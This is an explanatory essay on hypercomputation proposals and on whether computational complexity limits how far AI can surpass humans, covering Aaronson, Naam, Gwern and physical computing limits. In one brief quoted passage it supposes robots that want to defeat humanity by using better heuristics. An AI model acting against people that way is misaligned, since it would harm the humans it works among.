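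The rule for limit stages settles Thomson's puzzle by definition. If 1 means on, a lamp that has switched on and off infinitely often ends up on. The rule also lets the machine solve the halting problem. The machine sets one square to 0, runs the program, changes the square to 1 if the program stops, and reads the square at the first limit stage. With more limit stages, it can determine whether any given statement of ordinary arithmetic is true.

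Infinite-time machines have limits of their own. Hamkins and Lewis show that no infinite-time machine can solve the halting problem for infinite-time machines, using an argument like the one for ordinary Turing machines. In their Lost Melody Theorem, they also prove that a machine can recognise some infinite sequences when given them but can't produce them, as a person may recognise a tune without being able to hum it.

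In a later survey, also called *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, Hamkins traces the idea to Jeff Kidder, who defined the machines in 1989. More recently, Weerawarana and Braun (2025) presented them in *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* as a framework for hypercomputation, with the halting problem as the leading example. This work shows that the idea of a machine stronger than Turing's is coherent, but not that such a machine could exist. The philosopher Toby Ord drew this distinction in a 2004 exchange with Davis, *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*. He said that the mathematical study of these models is as sound as the rest of computability theory, but that whether a physical hypercomputer is possible is an open question about the world.

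### A computer in orbit around a black hole

Another way to fit an endless computation into a finite wait is to run the computer at its normal speed while less time passes for the person waiting. In Einstein's theory of relativity, clocks that take different paths through space and time can measure different amounts of time between the same two meetings. In 1992 the philosopher of physics Mark Hogarth asked whether the difference could be infinite, so that an observer could view an eternity in a finite time.

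The equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, have solutions in which an observer can learn the outcome of an endless computation in a finite time. These solutions, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, each contain a path on which a clock would tick forever and an event that signals from every point of the path can reach. A computer travels along the path, and an observer travels to the event in a finite time by their own clock. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* explains how Hogarth used this arrangement in 1994. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if it stops, so an observer who reaches the event without receiving a signal knows that the program never stops.

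Etesi and Németi turned this into a fairly detailed design in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002), using a slowly rotating black hole. It works as follows:

1. The observer and the computer start together outside the black hole and agree on a program and a coded signal.
2. The computer goes into a stable circular orbit and runs the program. It will send the signal if the program stops.
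3. The observer falls into the black hole with a copy of the program. A rotating black hole has two horizons, one inside the other. The observer crosses the outer one and reaches the inner one after a finite time by their own clock.
4. By then, any signal that the computer ever sends has reached the observer. If there was no signal, the program never stops.

The computer and the observer both move freely under gravity, so neither has to withstand enormous acceleration. The observer may receive false signals, but expects only finitely many and can check each one. The observer can tell from a signal's arrival time roughly when the computer sent it, and can then run the copy of the program up to that point to see whether it really stops.

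The black hole has to rotate (or carry an electric charge). In the simplest kind of black hole, the observer would hit the singularity, where the theory breaks down, before the computer's later signals arrived. In a rotating one, the singularity is a ring, and the observer can cross the inner horizon without hitting the ring. Etesi and Németi point out that rotating black holes probably exist, and that one may be at the centre of our galaxy.

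Their main example is the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The computer derives every theorem in turn and sends a signal if it finds a contradiction. They also show that using two kinds of signal lets the arrangement answer harder questions, such as whether one program stops while another runs forever. The arrangement still can't compute everything. Each design has a finite description, so the counting argument that limits Turing machines applies too.

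One of the design's several problems is its memory. A computer with a fixed number of possible memory states must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A larger ordinary computer could detect the repetition, so no black hole is necessary. As Borsten and Kim (2026) note in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, a computer with finite memory is a finite automaton, however long it runs. To avoid this limit, the orbiting computer would have to keep adding memory forever, which would require an unlimited supply of material.

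Another problem is that infinite time outside the black hole passes in a finite time for the observer. Light that arrives near the inner horizon is therefore compressed to higher and higher frequencies, and its energy grows without limit. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer can calculate this effect in advance and adjust its signal, as far as the theory allows. But the computer cannot control other light that falls into the black hole.

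Borsten and Kim add objections from quantum theory. Black holes slowly lose energy through radiation and eventually evaporate, so the computer can't orbit one forever. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at the same temperature might prevent this, but the computer would then sit in that radiation, and eventually a particle energetic enough to destroy it would arrive. The expected time until this happens grows exponentially with the energy that the computer can survive, but it is always finite. If no signal arrives, the observer can't tell whether the program runs forever or the computer broke down first.

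Borsten and Kim also argue that quantum gravity would turn the inner horizon into a barrier that burns up anyone who tries to cross it. The observer could then perform the trick only once, and would die at the end. This part of their case depends on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, whereas the evaporation of black holes has a much firmer theoretical basis.

Etesi and Németi can accept much of this. They claim that the limits of computation depend on which physical theory one assumes, and that classical general relativity, which leaves out quantum effects, would allow a hypercomputer. They say explicitly that other theories might give a different answer. Davis, in a comment quoted in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, found the theoretical question interesting but asked whether anyone could build a device to exploit the effect. A related doubt is whether realistic spacetimes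 have the Malament-Hogarth property. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) connects this to cosmic censorship, the conjecture that such breakdowns of predictability don't occur in nature.

### Neural networks with real-number weights

Siegelmann's proposal is based on networks of simple units called neurons, which she studied in the early 1990s as a doctoral student of Eduardo Sontag. It needs neither infinite speed nor a black hole. At each step, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Its output is this total, except that a total below 0 becomes 0 and a total above 1 becomes 1. The number of neurons is fixed, and the network has no tape.

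If the weights are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. A neuron's value can represent a stack, with the top symbol as the first digit after the decimal point, so 0.101 can represent a stack holding 1, 0 and 1. To add a 1 on top, the network divides by 10 and adds 0.1, which gives 0.1101. To remove it, the network subtracts 0.1 and multiplies by 10. Two such stacks can represent a tape, one for the squares to the left of the scanned square and one for the rest. The actual construction spaces the values more widely so that a neuron can easily detect which symbol is on top.

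If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can compute more than a Turing machine can. Siegelmann, in *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity*, recalls that this surprised her because she had been trying to prove the opposite. Her laboratory's page *Super-Turing Computation* states that the model can solve the halting problem.

A single number can encode which programs stop. If we make a numbered list of all programs, each with its input, we can define r as the number between 0 and 1 whose nth decimal digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. If programs 1, 3 and 4 stop and programs 2 and 5 run forever, r begins 0.10110.

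To find out whether program 4 stops, we multiply r by 10 and get 1.0110. The digit in front of the point is the answer for program 1. Removing it and multiplying by 10 again gives 0.110, so the answer for program 2 is 0. Two more rounds give 1 for program 3 and 1 for program 4, so program 4 stops. A network with r as one of its weights can carry out these steps, and the number it needs to reach the answer for program n is roughly proportional to n.

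The number r exists, because each program either stops or doesn't. But no Turing machine can calculate its digits, since calculating them would solve the halting problem. The network reads the digits from a weight that already contains them, rather than calculating them.

Davis made this complaint in *Precision and Turing-computability*. He wrote that Siegelmann's weights are in effect inputs, though she doesn't call them that, and that by allowing arbitrary inputs "she gets arbitrary outputs". He thought this unremarkable and called the claim to have gone beyond Turing's limit misleading. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Davis (2004) argued more generally that the claims of hypercomputation amount to little more than the observation that uncomputable inputs can produce uncomputable outputs, and that no accepted physical theory can deal with real numbers of infinite precision.

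His charge is right about r. To set the weight correctly, an engineer would first need to know which programs stop. A weight with only its first million digits correct would give the right answers for a million programs, but an ordinary computer could store the same answers in a table. No one could confirm that the weight was correct either, because any finite number of correct answers is compatible with a mistake in the next digit, and for a program that runs forever there may be no independent way to check the answer.

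*Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) explains why one might hope to find a suitable number in nature. Many physical theories assume that quantities such as position and velocity can take any real value, and most real numbers are uncomputable. If the theories are exactly right, uncomputable quantities are everywhere. But an uncomputable number chosen at random would not help solve the halting problem, because its digits are unrelated to which programs stop. Copeland and Proudfoot imagined a physical oracle that stores an exact amount of electricity whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem, but they gave no way of finding the right amount.

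Davis's charge doesn't apply to every hypercomputer. The accelerating machine and the computer orbiting a black hole start with ordinary finite programs and no uncomputable numbers. They do need infinitely many steps, but that is a separate physical requirement. Davis didn't claim to have proved hypercomputers impossible. In a passage that Ord (2004) quotes, he said that some unknown physical process might compute the uncomputable, and recalled that he had raised the possibility in his 1958 book. He thought there were conceptual problems in understanding what this would mean.

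To the objection that her networks need infinite precision, Siegelmann replies that a computation of T steps never uses more than the first T binary digits of a weight. She compares this to a Turing machine's tape, which is infinite in theory although any finite computation uses only part of it. The result is correct, but the comparison overlooks that the extra tape is blank, so anyone can supply it, while the extra digits of the weight carry new information and have to be right.

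She answers that a network could acquire the digits by learning, starting with rational weights and making them more precise as it gained experience of its environment. At any moment it would be equivalent to some Turing machine, but no single Turing machine would match its whole history, because the environment would keep changing it in ways that no program had fixed in advance. Some object that nature may contain no uncomputable quantities. She replies that nobody knows whether nature is limited to what repetitive, unintelligent steps can produce.

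This is probably Siegelmann's best reply, but it moves the source of the extra power from the network to the environment. If the environment supplies uncomputable information, an ordinary computer given the same information can also produce uncomputable outputs. If it doesn't, the network stays within Turing's limit. Siegelmann also claims that any system able to adapt its own program exceeds Turing's limit, and that living things therefore do too. That isn't so, because a universal machine can treat its program as data and change it, and programs that learn from experience run on ordinary computers.

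She also describes a machine that tosses a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. More tosses give a more precise estimate of that probability, but each further decimal digit takes about a hundred times as many tosses. Davis's objection applies here too, because someone has to find a coin with the right probability.

Noise is a further difficulty for all networks of this kind. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even a very small amount of noise in the neurons' values reduces such networks to the power of finite automata. The values all lie between 0 and 1, so if noise blurs each one slightly, the network can reliably tell apart only a limited number of them, which limits its memory. Networks with rational weights, which match Turing machines when there is no noise, also store their memory in ever finer digits, so noise reduces them to finite automata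 too.

Siegelmann replies that a designer worried about noise could use neurons of fixed precision and let the network grow by adding more. She also suggests that apparent noise in living things may carry useful information. Growth does answer Maass and Orponen's result, because a growing network has unlimited memory. But if the network grows by a computable rule, a Turing machine can simulate it. To do more, the network would have to grow in an uncomputable way, which again raises the question of where the uncomputable information comes from.

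### Kieu's quantum proposal

The physicist Tien Kieu proposed in 2002 that a quantum system could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine, for any equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while x² = 2y² + 3 has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no Turing machine can do this for every equation. They also showed how to turn any program into an equation that has a solution if and only if the program stops. A device that solved Hilbert's tenth problem would therefore also solve the halting problem.

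Kieu's device represents each unknown by a quantum system with infinitely many energy levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The experimenter sets the energy of each combination of levels to the square of the difference between the two sides of the equation. For x² = 2y² + 1 the lowest energy is 0, because the two sides are equal when x is 3 and y is 2. For x² = 2y² + 3 the lowest is 1, which occurs when x is 2 and y is 1. Measuring the lowest energy would therefore show whether the equation has a solution.

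Kieu relies on the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics to reach the lowest energy. Under suitable conditions, a system that starts in its lowest energy state stays in the lowest state if its surroundings change slowly enough. The experimenter starts with a simple system whose lowest state is known and gradually changes it into one that represents the equation.

The process must run slowly enough, but the required time differs from one equation to another, and there is no general way to calculate it in advance. Kieu proposed repeating the process more and more slowly until one state turns up in more than half of the measurements, and claimed that this state is the lowest. Warren Smith published counterexamples in which a state passes this test without being the lowest. Kieu replied that the failure came from Smith's use of a cut-off system with only finitely many levels, and that the test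 should still work under the right conditions. This reply is seriously limited, because the proposal needs a test that provably works for every equation.

Andrew Hodges objected more broadly that the device needs unlimited precision. Suppose the experimenter sets the 2 in x² = 2y² + 3 wrong by one part in a million. This hardly matters for small numbers, but when y reaches 1,000, the difference between the two sides is off by 2, enough to hide a real solution or create a false one. The device is supposed to search all whole numbers, so no fixed level of precision is enough. Even with perfect precision, an experimenter who measured an energy of 1 would need a reliable test to know whether the equation had no solution or the process had gone too fast.

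## The view that the ceiling is real but leaves room for vast differences

None of these proposals gives a practical way to compute more than a Turing machine can, but the prediction that AI will far surpass us doesn't depend on one. Two machines that can compute the same functions may still differ enormously in speed, memory and the quality of their methods, and those differences determine what each can finish in the time it has.

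The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Aaronson on Singularity*, agreed with Aaronson that AIs would be comprehensible to us. He still thought that whole brain emulation, a kind of AI that copies a particular person's brain on a computer, deserved more attention than global warming, and he expected it within about half a century. An emulated person would think as humans do, so we could understand her as well as we understand each other. She would matter because her owners could copy her and run her faster.

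### Levels below the ceiling

Computability theory ignores time. With a time limit, the single level that Turing machines occupy splits into infinitely many. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that, for any reasonable time limit, there are problems that no Turing machine can solve within the limit but that one can solve with slightly more time. This result is called the time hierarchy theorem. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but not in n² steps.

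In his introduction to Ryan Williams's obituary *Juris Hartmanis (1928-2022)* (2022), Aaronson describes the proof as an adaptation of Turing's undecidability theorems. It is essentially the halting argument with a time limit. The proof uses a machine, D, that reads the text of a program, of length n, and runs the program on that same text for at most n² of the program's steps. D answers no if the program answers yes in that time, and yes otherwise. If some program always gave the same answers as D and always finished within n² steps, then D, given that program's text, would run it to the end and give the opposite answer, so no such program exists. D always stops, so the problem it solves is computable. It needs more than n² steps only because it has to simulate the program and count its steps, and n³ steps are more than enough for long inputs.

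The argument also works for a limit of 2^n steps, or any larger limit that a machine can calculate, so there is no hardest computable problem. A similar theorem holds for memory. Finite automata, which have fixed memory, are at the bottom of the memory hierarchy, and there are infinitely many levels between them and Turing machines.

Memory and time limit each other. A machine can't use more squares of tape than it takes steps, so a fast method never needs a huge memory. A machine with s bits of memory has at most about 2^s possible arrangements, so it can't run for more steps than that without repeating an arrangement. But even 300 bits allow about 10^90 arrangements, so a computation that needs little memory can still take longer than anyone could wait.

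These levels rank problems rather than minds, since any Turing-complete machine can run a method from any level. The theorem doesn't determine how much better one machine will be than another at a given task. It matters to Aaronson's argument because the claim that "every machine can simulate every other" leaves out almost everything that decides whether a machine can solve a problem in practice.

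### Polynomial and exponential time

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers have paid too much attention to which problems are computable and too little to the time and memory they need. He admits that the difference between 10 and 20 seconds is a matter for engineers, but argues that the gaps in complexity theory are usually so large that we should treat them as differences in kind. One example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

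The main dividing line is between polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, and exponential time, where it grows like 2^n. The table compares how long an n³ method and a 2^n method take on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Size n | Steps at n³ | Steps at 2^n | Time for the 2^n method |
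|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 1 second |
| 80 | 512,000 | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 2 weeks |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40,000 years |
| 120 | 1,728,000 | 1.3 × 10^36 | about 42 billion years |

The n³ method never takes more than two trillionths of a second here. A clerk using it by hand, at one step a second, would solve the problem of size 100 in twelve days, while the supercomputer using the 2^n method would need 40,000 years. A better method can therefore matter more than any realistic advantage in speed.

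Extra speed helps much more with the n³ method than with the 2^n method. A computer a million times faster could use the n³ method on inputs 100 times as long in the same time, because 100³ is a million. With the 2^n method, it could only go from inputs of size 80 to inputs of size 100, because 2^20 is about a million.

The dividing line is imperfect. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000, although the first is exponential and the second polynomial. For an input of size 2, the polynomial method would already need 2^10000 steps. Such cases are rare, and for most problems studied so far, polynomial methods are usable and exponential ones are not.

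P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A large Sudoku is an example, since a completed grid is easy to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that their solutions are easy to check but hard to find. There is no accepted proof of this.

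The question affects how much a machine could discover. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the task of determining whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Unlike Hilbert's original decision problem, this is computable, because a computer could try every string up to that length. For n = 1,000, though, it would have to check about 2^1000 strings, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before it finished. Gödel saw that a much faster method might exist. If one took only about n or n² steps, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. If P and NP differ, no one, however intelligent, can devise a method that performs Gödel's task efficiently for every statement.

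### A slowdown of a million, and of 10^20

An AI can think so much faster than a human that the human can't keep up, even if both use the same methods. In a debate with Hanson, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking or cooling it. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. For each operation at a synapse (a connection between neurons), the brain gives off around a million times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for a one-bit operation at room temperature.

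The brain uses about 20 watts. If it ran a million times faster with the same energy per operation, it would use 20 megawatts, and the heat would destroy it. If each operation used a millionth of the energy, it would use 20 watts again. No existing chip comes close to that minimum energy per operation, and an operation at a synapse may be equivalent to many one-bit operations. The estimate is therefore evidence that human speed is far below a physical limit, but not that anyone will know how to build the faster brain.

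At this speed, the brain would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds and a century of thinking in under an hour. But the rest of the world would not speed up. Alexander Kruel raised a similar point in his 2012 exchange with Aaronson, asking how an AI could solve important problems without slow experiments. A two-year drug trial would still take two years, though the brain might need far fewer trials if it thought harder about each one.

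Yudkowsky also argued that speed is only one of several things that could change. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, and four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, even though a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of ours. He concluded that adding people, adding time, enlarging the brain and redesigning it all have different effects. His chimpanzee example is a good reason to doubt that a much larger brain would be like a faster human one.

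Aaronson's conjecture allows for a slowdown far greater than a factor of a million. With his suggested k of 10^20, a person would need three trillion years to work through one second of the AI's thought, which is more than 200 times the age of the universe. Working for eighty years without sleep, they would get through 25 trillionths of a second. If all eight billion people alive could share the work perfectly, they would get through about a fifth of a second in the same eighty years.

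k could be that large for a simulation on paper. If an AI ran on a computer that did 10^18 operations a second, and a person took 100 seconds to do each one by hand, k would be 10^20. The simulation would also need a lot of paper. If the AI had 100 terabytes of memory and each sheet held 2,000 characters, writing down its state once would take 50 billion sheets, a stack about 5,000 kilometres high.

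Gwern Branwen makes the same objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, using the example of an ant. Perhaps an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. He adds that even with enough time, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant.

A defender of the conjecture can reply that understanding doesn't require following every step. A historian can understand a war without knowing what each soldier did. But if k is 10^20, someone who had ten years to study one second of the AI's thought could look at only about one part in 300 billion of it. She would have to depend on a summary written by the AI itself or another machine. This might work well, but the Church-Turing thesis doesn't guarantee that a summary short enough for her to read would contain what she needed.

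In 2012 Aaronson wrote that the issue was "merely" that k could be so large. This is in some tension with his essay from a year earlier, in which he argued that very large differences in quantity are differences in kind. He could answer that k is fixed for each AI, and that complexity theorists ignore fixed factors because they care about how the work grows with the size of the problem. That is a fair defence of the conjecture as mathematics, but for a person with eighty years to live, a fixed factor of 10^20 is as much of a barrier as an exponential one.

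### Naam's argument that complexity would hold AI back

Complexity has so far made the ceiling look less reassuring, but the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam used it to argue the other way, in two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross. He argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until they far surpass us in a very short time. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, called both posts excellent but disagreed with them, comparing the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying a series of poorly known probabilities.

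Naam's main example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so fast with their size. He thought designing intelligence might be similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, the AI can do twice as much work. But it can only design an AI about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself, so Naam concluded that this would not lead to runaway improvement.

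This calculation has a mistake, or at least a missing assumption. The team had an intelligence of 1 and built an AI with an intelligence of 2. By the same square rule, an AI that works twice as well for the same length of time should build one with an intelligence of 2 times the square root of 2, or about 2.8, which is 40% higher than its own. It would build a worse AI than itself only if it had much less time or equipment than the team.

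Naam's second post used a better model, which one of his readers had put into a spreadsheet. Here an AI with an intelligence of 1 can build one of 2, and the different curves show what happens under different rules for how the difficulty grows. On the simplest reading of these assumptions, with the same time and hardware for each generation, the results are:

| How difficulty grows | Successive levels of intelligence | Where they end |
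|---|---|---|
| In proportion to intelligence | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | no limit |
| With its square | 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 |
| Exponentially | 1, 2, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1 | about 3.15 |

Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence itself prevents a runaway. The model supports this as long as resources stay fixed. But if an AI at level 4 on the square rule gets twice as much hardware, it can build an AI at about level 5.7, and if every later generation has that same doubled amount, the levels approach 8. If the hardware doubles again with each generation, the levels grow without limit. Gwern also makes this objection, and points out that an AI could in any case match its own level by copying itself.

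Gwern also thinks "escape velocity" is the wrong test. Neither I. J. Good nor Vernor Vinge, who developed the idea of an intelligence explosion, claimed that intelligence would grow forever. Progress could stop at a physical limit far above human intelligence. As Gwern puts it, a runaway train doesn't have to approach the speed of light to escape its driver. In Naam's own model, even the exponential rule ends with an AI about three times as good at AI research as the one that started the process.

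Some kinds of improvement do run out. Aaronson recalled a talk by Virginia Vassilevska Williams on a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.373 steps. She found it with the help of a computer search, which was limited partly by the time it took to multiply such tables. A faster method could therefore help to find a still faster one. But no method can take fewer than n² steps, because the answer has n² entries. For tables with 10,000 rows, even a perfect method would be at most about 30 times faster than hers, ignoring fixed costs. Nobody knows of a similar limit for intelligence as a whole.

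### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

To assess the general argument from complexity, Gwern fills in the steps that its supporters leave out. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP.
2. No one can solve such tasks unless they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than everyone else.
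4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

The argument's conclusion is that AI will never matter very much. Gwern thinks the reasoning is valid but nearly every premise is doubtful or false, and one false premise is enough to break the argument.

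The claim that most tasks are hard relies on theorems about exact answers in the worst case, but people usually need a good answer in an ordinary case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. These results also count against the premise that people can solve hard problems only when they are small.

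An agent can also change the task. The chemists in Naam's example use approximations because the exact physics is too hard. Warehouse owners put markings on the floor so that their robots don't have to see as well as people do. Codes are a harder case for Gwern's argument, because cryptographers choose problems that are difficult on average as well as in the worst case. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency got round many codes by stealing keys and tampering with equipment, without solving the mathematical problems.

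Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, argued that some mathematics is so complex that people who work on it need never fear for their jobs. Gwern replies that chess and Go are complex in the same sense, and computers already beat everyone at them. The theorems about Go apply to boards of any size, so we can learn little from them about how well a machine can play on the usual 19 by 19 board.

Gwern argues less convincingly against the claim that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems. He replies that better programs and hardware can make a computer many times faster, and that a powerful agent can acquire more computers. This doesn't help much with a task that really takes 2^n steps, since a millionfold advantage adds only about 20 to the size of the problem the agent can solve. Doubling the size from 100 to 200 would take about 10^30 times as much computing power. He is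 right that the advantage can be large for tasks that have an n³ method or a good approximation. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the first.

Gwern's reply about rewards is much better. A sprinter can win a race by a hundredth of a second and take the whole prize. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot by cutting its costs by one or two per cent. Gwern also compares animals by their number of neurons. A mouse has about 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. He thinks each extra neuron has added less than the one before, yet the human brain has been enough to take people to the moon. The comparison is rough, because brains differ in design as well as size, but it shows that extra brainpower can have enormous practical effects even when its returns diminish.

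Small advantages also build up over time. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. By the standard formula, Komodo should score about 94% against Carlsen. If no games ended in draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Scientific research and business also involve long series of decisions, so a modest advantage in each decision can produce a very large advantage overall.

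Finally, an AI doesn't have to be better than a person at any task to change the world. Producing a human Go champion takes at least fifteen years and a search through millions of children, while anyone with the files can copy a Go program in minutes. Hanson's emulated people would be just as easy to copy, even if they were no cleverer than the originals. Gwern thinks that billions of human-level minds running on cheap hardware would transform society through numbers alone.

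Gwern's reply succeeds against the claim that complexity theory keeps AI close to human level. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson had similarly argued that if P and NP differ, the limit probably applies to brains as much as to computers, and that robots that wanted to defeat us would only need better imperfect methods than ours. The reply doesn't show how far above human level AI will get. Gwern accepts this and writes that anyone who wants to set a limit on that needs a much more detailed analysis of how computing power turns into performance, and performance into economic or military results.

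### What quantum computers change

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, but it can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. When someone said this on the novelist Ken MacLeod's blog in 2008, another reader asked whether anyone had proved it. The proof is simple. Describing the state of n qubits takes at most 2^n numbers, and each step of the quantum computer changes those numbers by a fixed rule. A Turing machine can track them as accurately as it needs to, and so calculate the probability of each answer.

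The simulation is extremely slow. For 300 qubits it would need about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Turing machine can use a modest amount of memory if it computes one contribution at a time and adds them up, but it still needs exponential time. This slowness threatens the extended Church-Turing thesis.

The best-known example is splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that takes polynomial time. The fastest known ordinary method takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length. But nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor in polynomial time. If they can, factoring doesn't count against the extended thesis, although simulating molecules and other quantum systems still might.

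Quantum computers offer a smaller gain when searching through many possibilities. Lov Grover's 1996 method needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps. A search through 2^100 possibilities would take about 2^50 quantum steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. A conventional supercomputer running a trillion times faster would need 40,000 years. But the number of quantum steps still grows exponentially, and a search through 2^200 possibilities would take about 2^100 of them. Most researchers doubt that quantum computers can solve the hardest problems in NP in polynomial time.

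Quantum computers therefore give an AI another way to be much faster than us at particular tasks. Gwern suggests that a quantum computer with a few hundred qubits might overcome some of the difficulties in Naam's chemistry example. But quantum computers don't remove the need for good methods in general.

The obvious repair to the extended thesis is to replace its Turing machine with a quantum computer. Theorists call the result the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, and even this may have exceptions. In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson considers whether someone who jumped into a black hole might see the answer to a problem too hard for quantum computers just before dying. He warns that the physics behind the question is much stranger than this picture. The problem is computable either way, so the question is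 how quickly it can be solved.

### The outer physical limits

Physics does limit how fast a computer can run. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. He used a theorem of quantum mechanics that limits how many times a second a system can change from one clearly distinct state to another. The maximum is four times the system's energy divided by Planck's constant, a very small number that sets the scale of quantum effects. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, and putting that into the formula gives Lloyd's figure. To reach it, a computer would have to turn all its mass into energy for computing, which would make it resemble a nuclear explosion.

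Rough estimates of the human brain's computing speed are often around 10^15 operations a second, though they vary by several powers of ten. If they are roughly right, Lloyd's limit for a similar mass is about 10^35 times higher, so the existence of a limit is no reason to expect machines to stop close to our level.

Aaronson's limits, from his 2012 reply to Kruel, are even higher. Current theories of gravity suggest that a region of space can hold at most about 10^69 qubits for each square metre of its surface, and that nothing can happen more often than about 10^43 times a second. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits the region an AI could ever use to a radius of about 10^61 Planck lengths, the smallest length that has a clear meaning in these theories. The maximum number of qubits is proportional to the surface area, so squaring the radius gives his total of 10^122. He warned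 that reaching these limits might take more energy than the observable universe contains, and that direct evidence about physics at this scale is scarce.

These figures limit operations and memory, which matters most for brute force. Using a method that takes 2^n steps, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could solve a problem of size 168 in a second and one of size 193 in a year. Even 10^122 qubits, each acting 10^43 times a second, would need 10^136 seconds to check Gödel's 2^1000 possible proofs one by one. A mathematician who sees the right idea can find a proof of that length in an afternoon, and we can't infer from a limit on operations how many such ideas a better mind would see.

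The limits also cap k for anyone who simulates an AI by hand. If the AI has a mass of one kilogram and performs only ordinary operations, a person doing one operation a second would need at most about 5 × 10^50 seconds, or roughly 10^43 years, to simulate each second of its thought.

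## Why the step from finite automata to Turing machines is not repeated

Faster hardware and better methods change what a machine can compute in the time available, but they don't let it compute anything a Turing machine can't. Ian Finlayson's claim that nothing is more powerful than a Turing machine holds for machines built from ordinary parts such as stacks and tapes. The easiest way to see why is to add these parts one at a time.

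### Adding stacks

A machine with one stack can recognize n a's followed by n b's, but not n a's, n b's and n c's, because checking the b's uses up the markers. With a second stack, the machine can keep them. It puts a marker on the first stack for each a, moves one to the second stack for each b, and removes one from the second stack for each c. It accepts if the first stack is empty just as the b's end and the second just as the c's end. If the strings also had d's, the machine could move the markers back while reading the c's and remove them while reading the d's. Two stacks are enough to extend this pattern to any number of letters.

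Two stacks can do everything that a tape can, as *Stack machines*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, explains. One stack, L, holds the symbols to the left of the scanned square, and the other, R, holds the symbols to its right, each with the symbol nearest the scanned square on top. The machine's state records the scanned symbol. To write a symbol and move left, the machine puts the new symbol on R and takes the top symbol off L, which becomes the scanned one. To move right, it does the same with the stacks swapped. If the stack it takes from is empty, the machine has reached a square it has never visited, which it treats as blank.

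Here are two steps of the machine that matches a's with b's, after it has crossed off the first a of aabb:

| Step | L (top at the right) | Scanned symbol | R (top at the left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In state 2 | X | a | bb |
| Go right | Xa | b | b |
| Write Y, go left, enter state 3 | X | a | Yb |

Each row, read from left to right, gives the contents of the tape.

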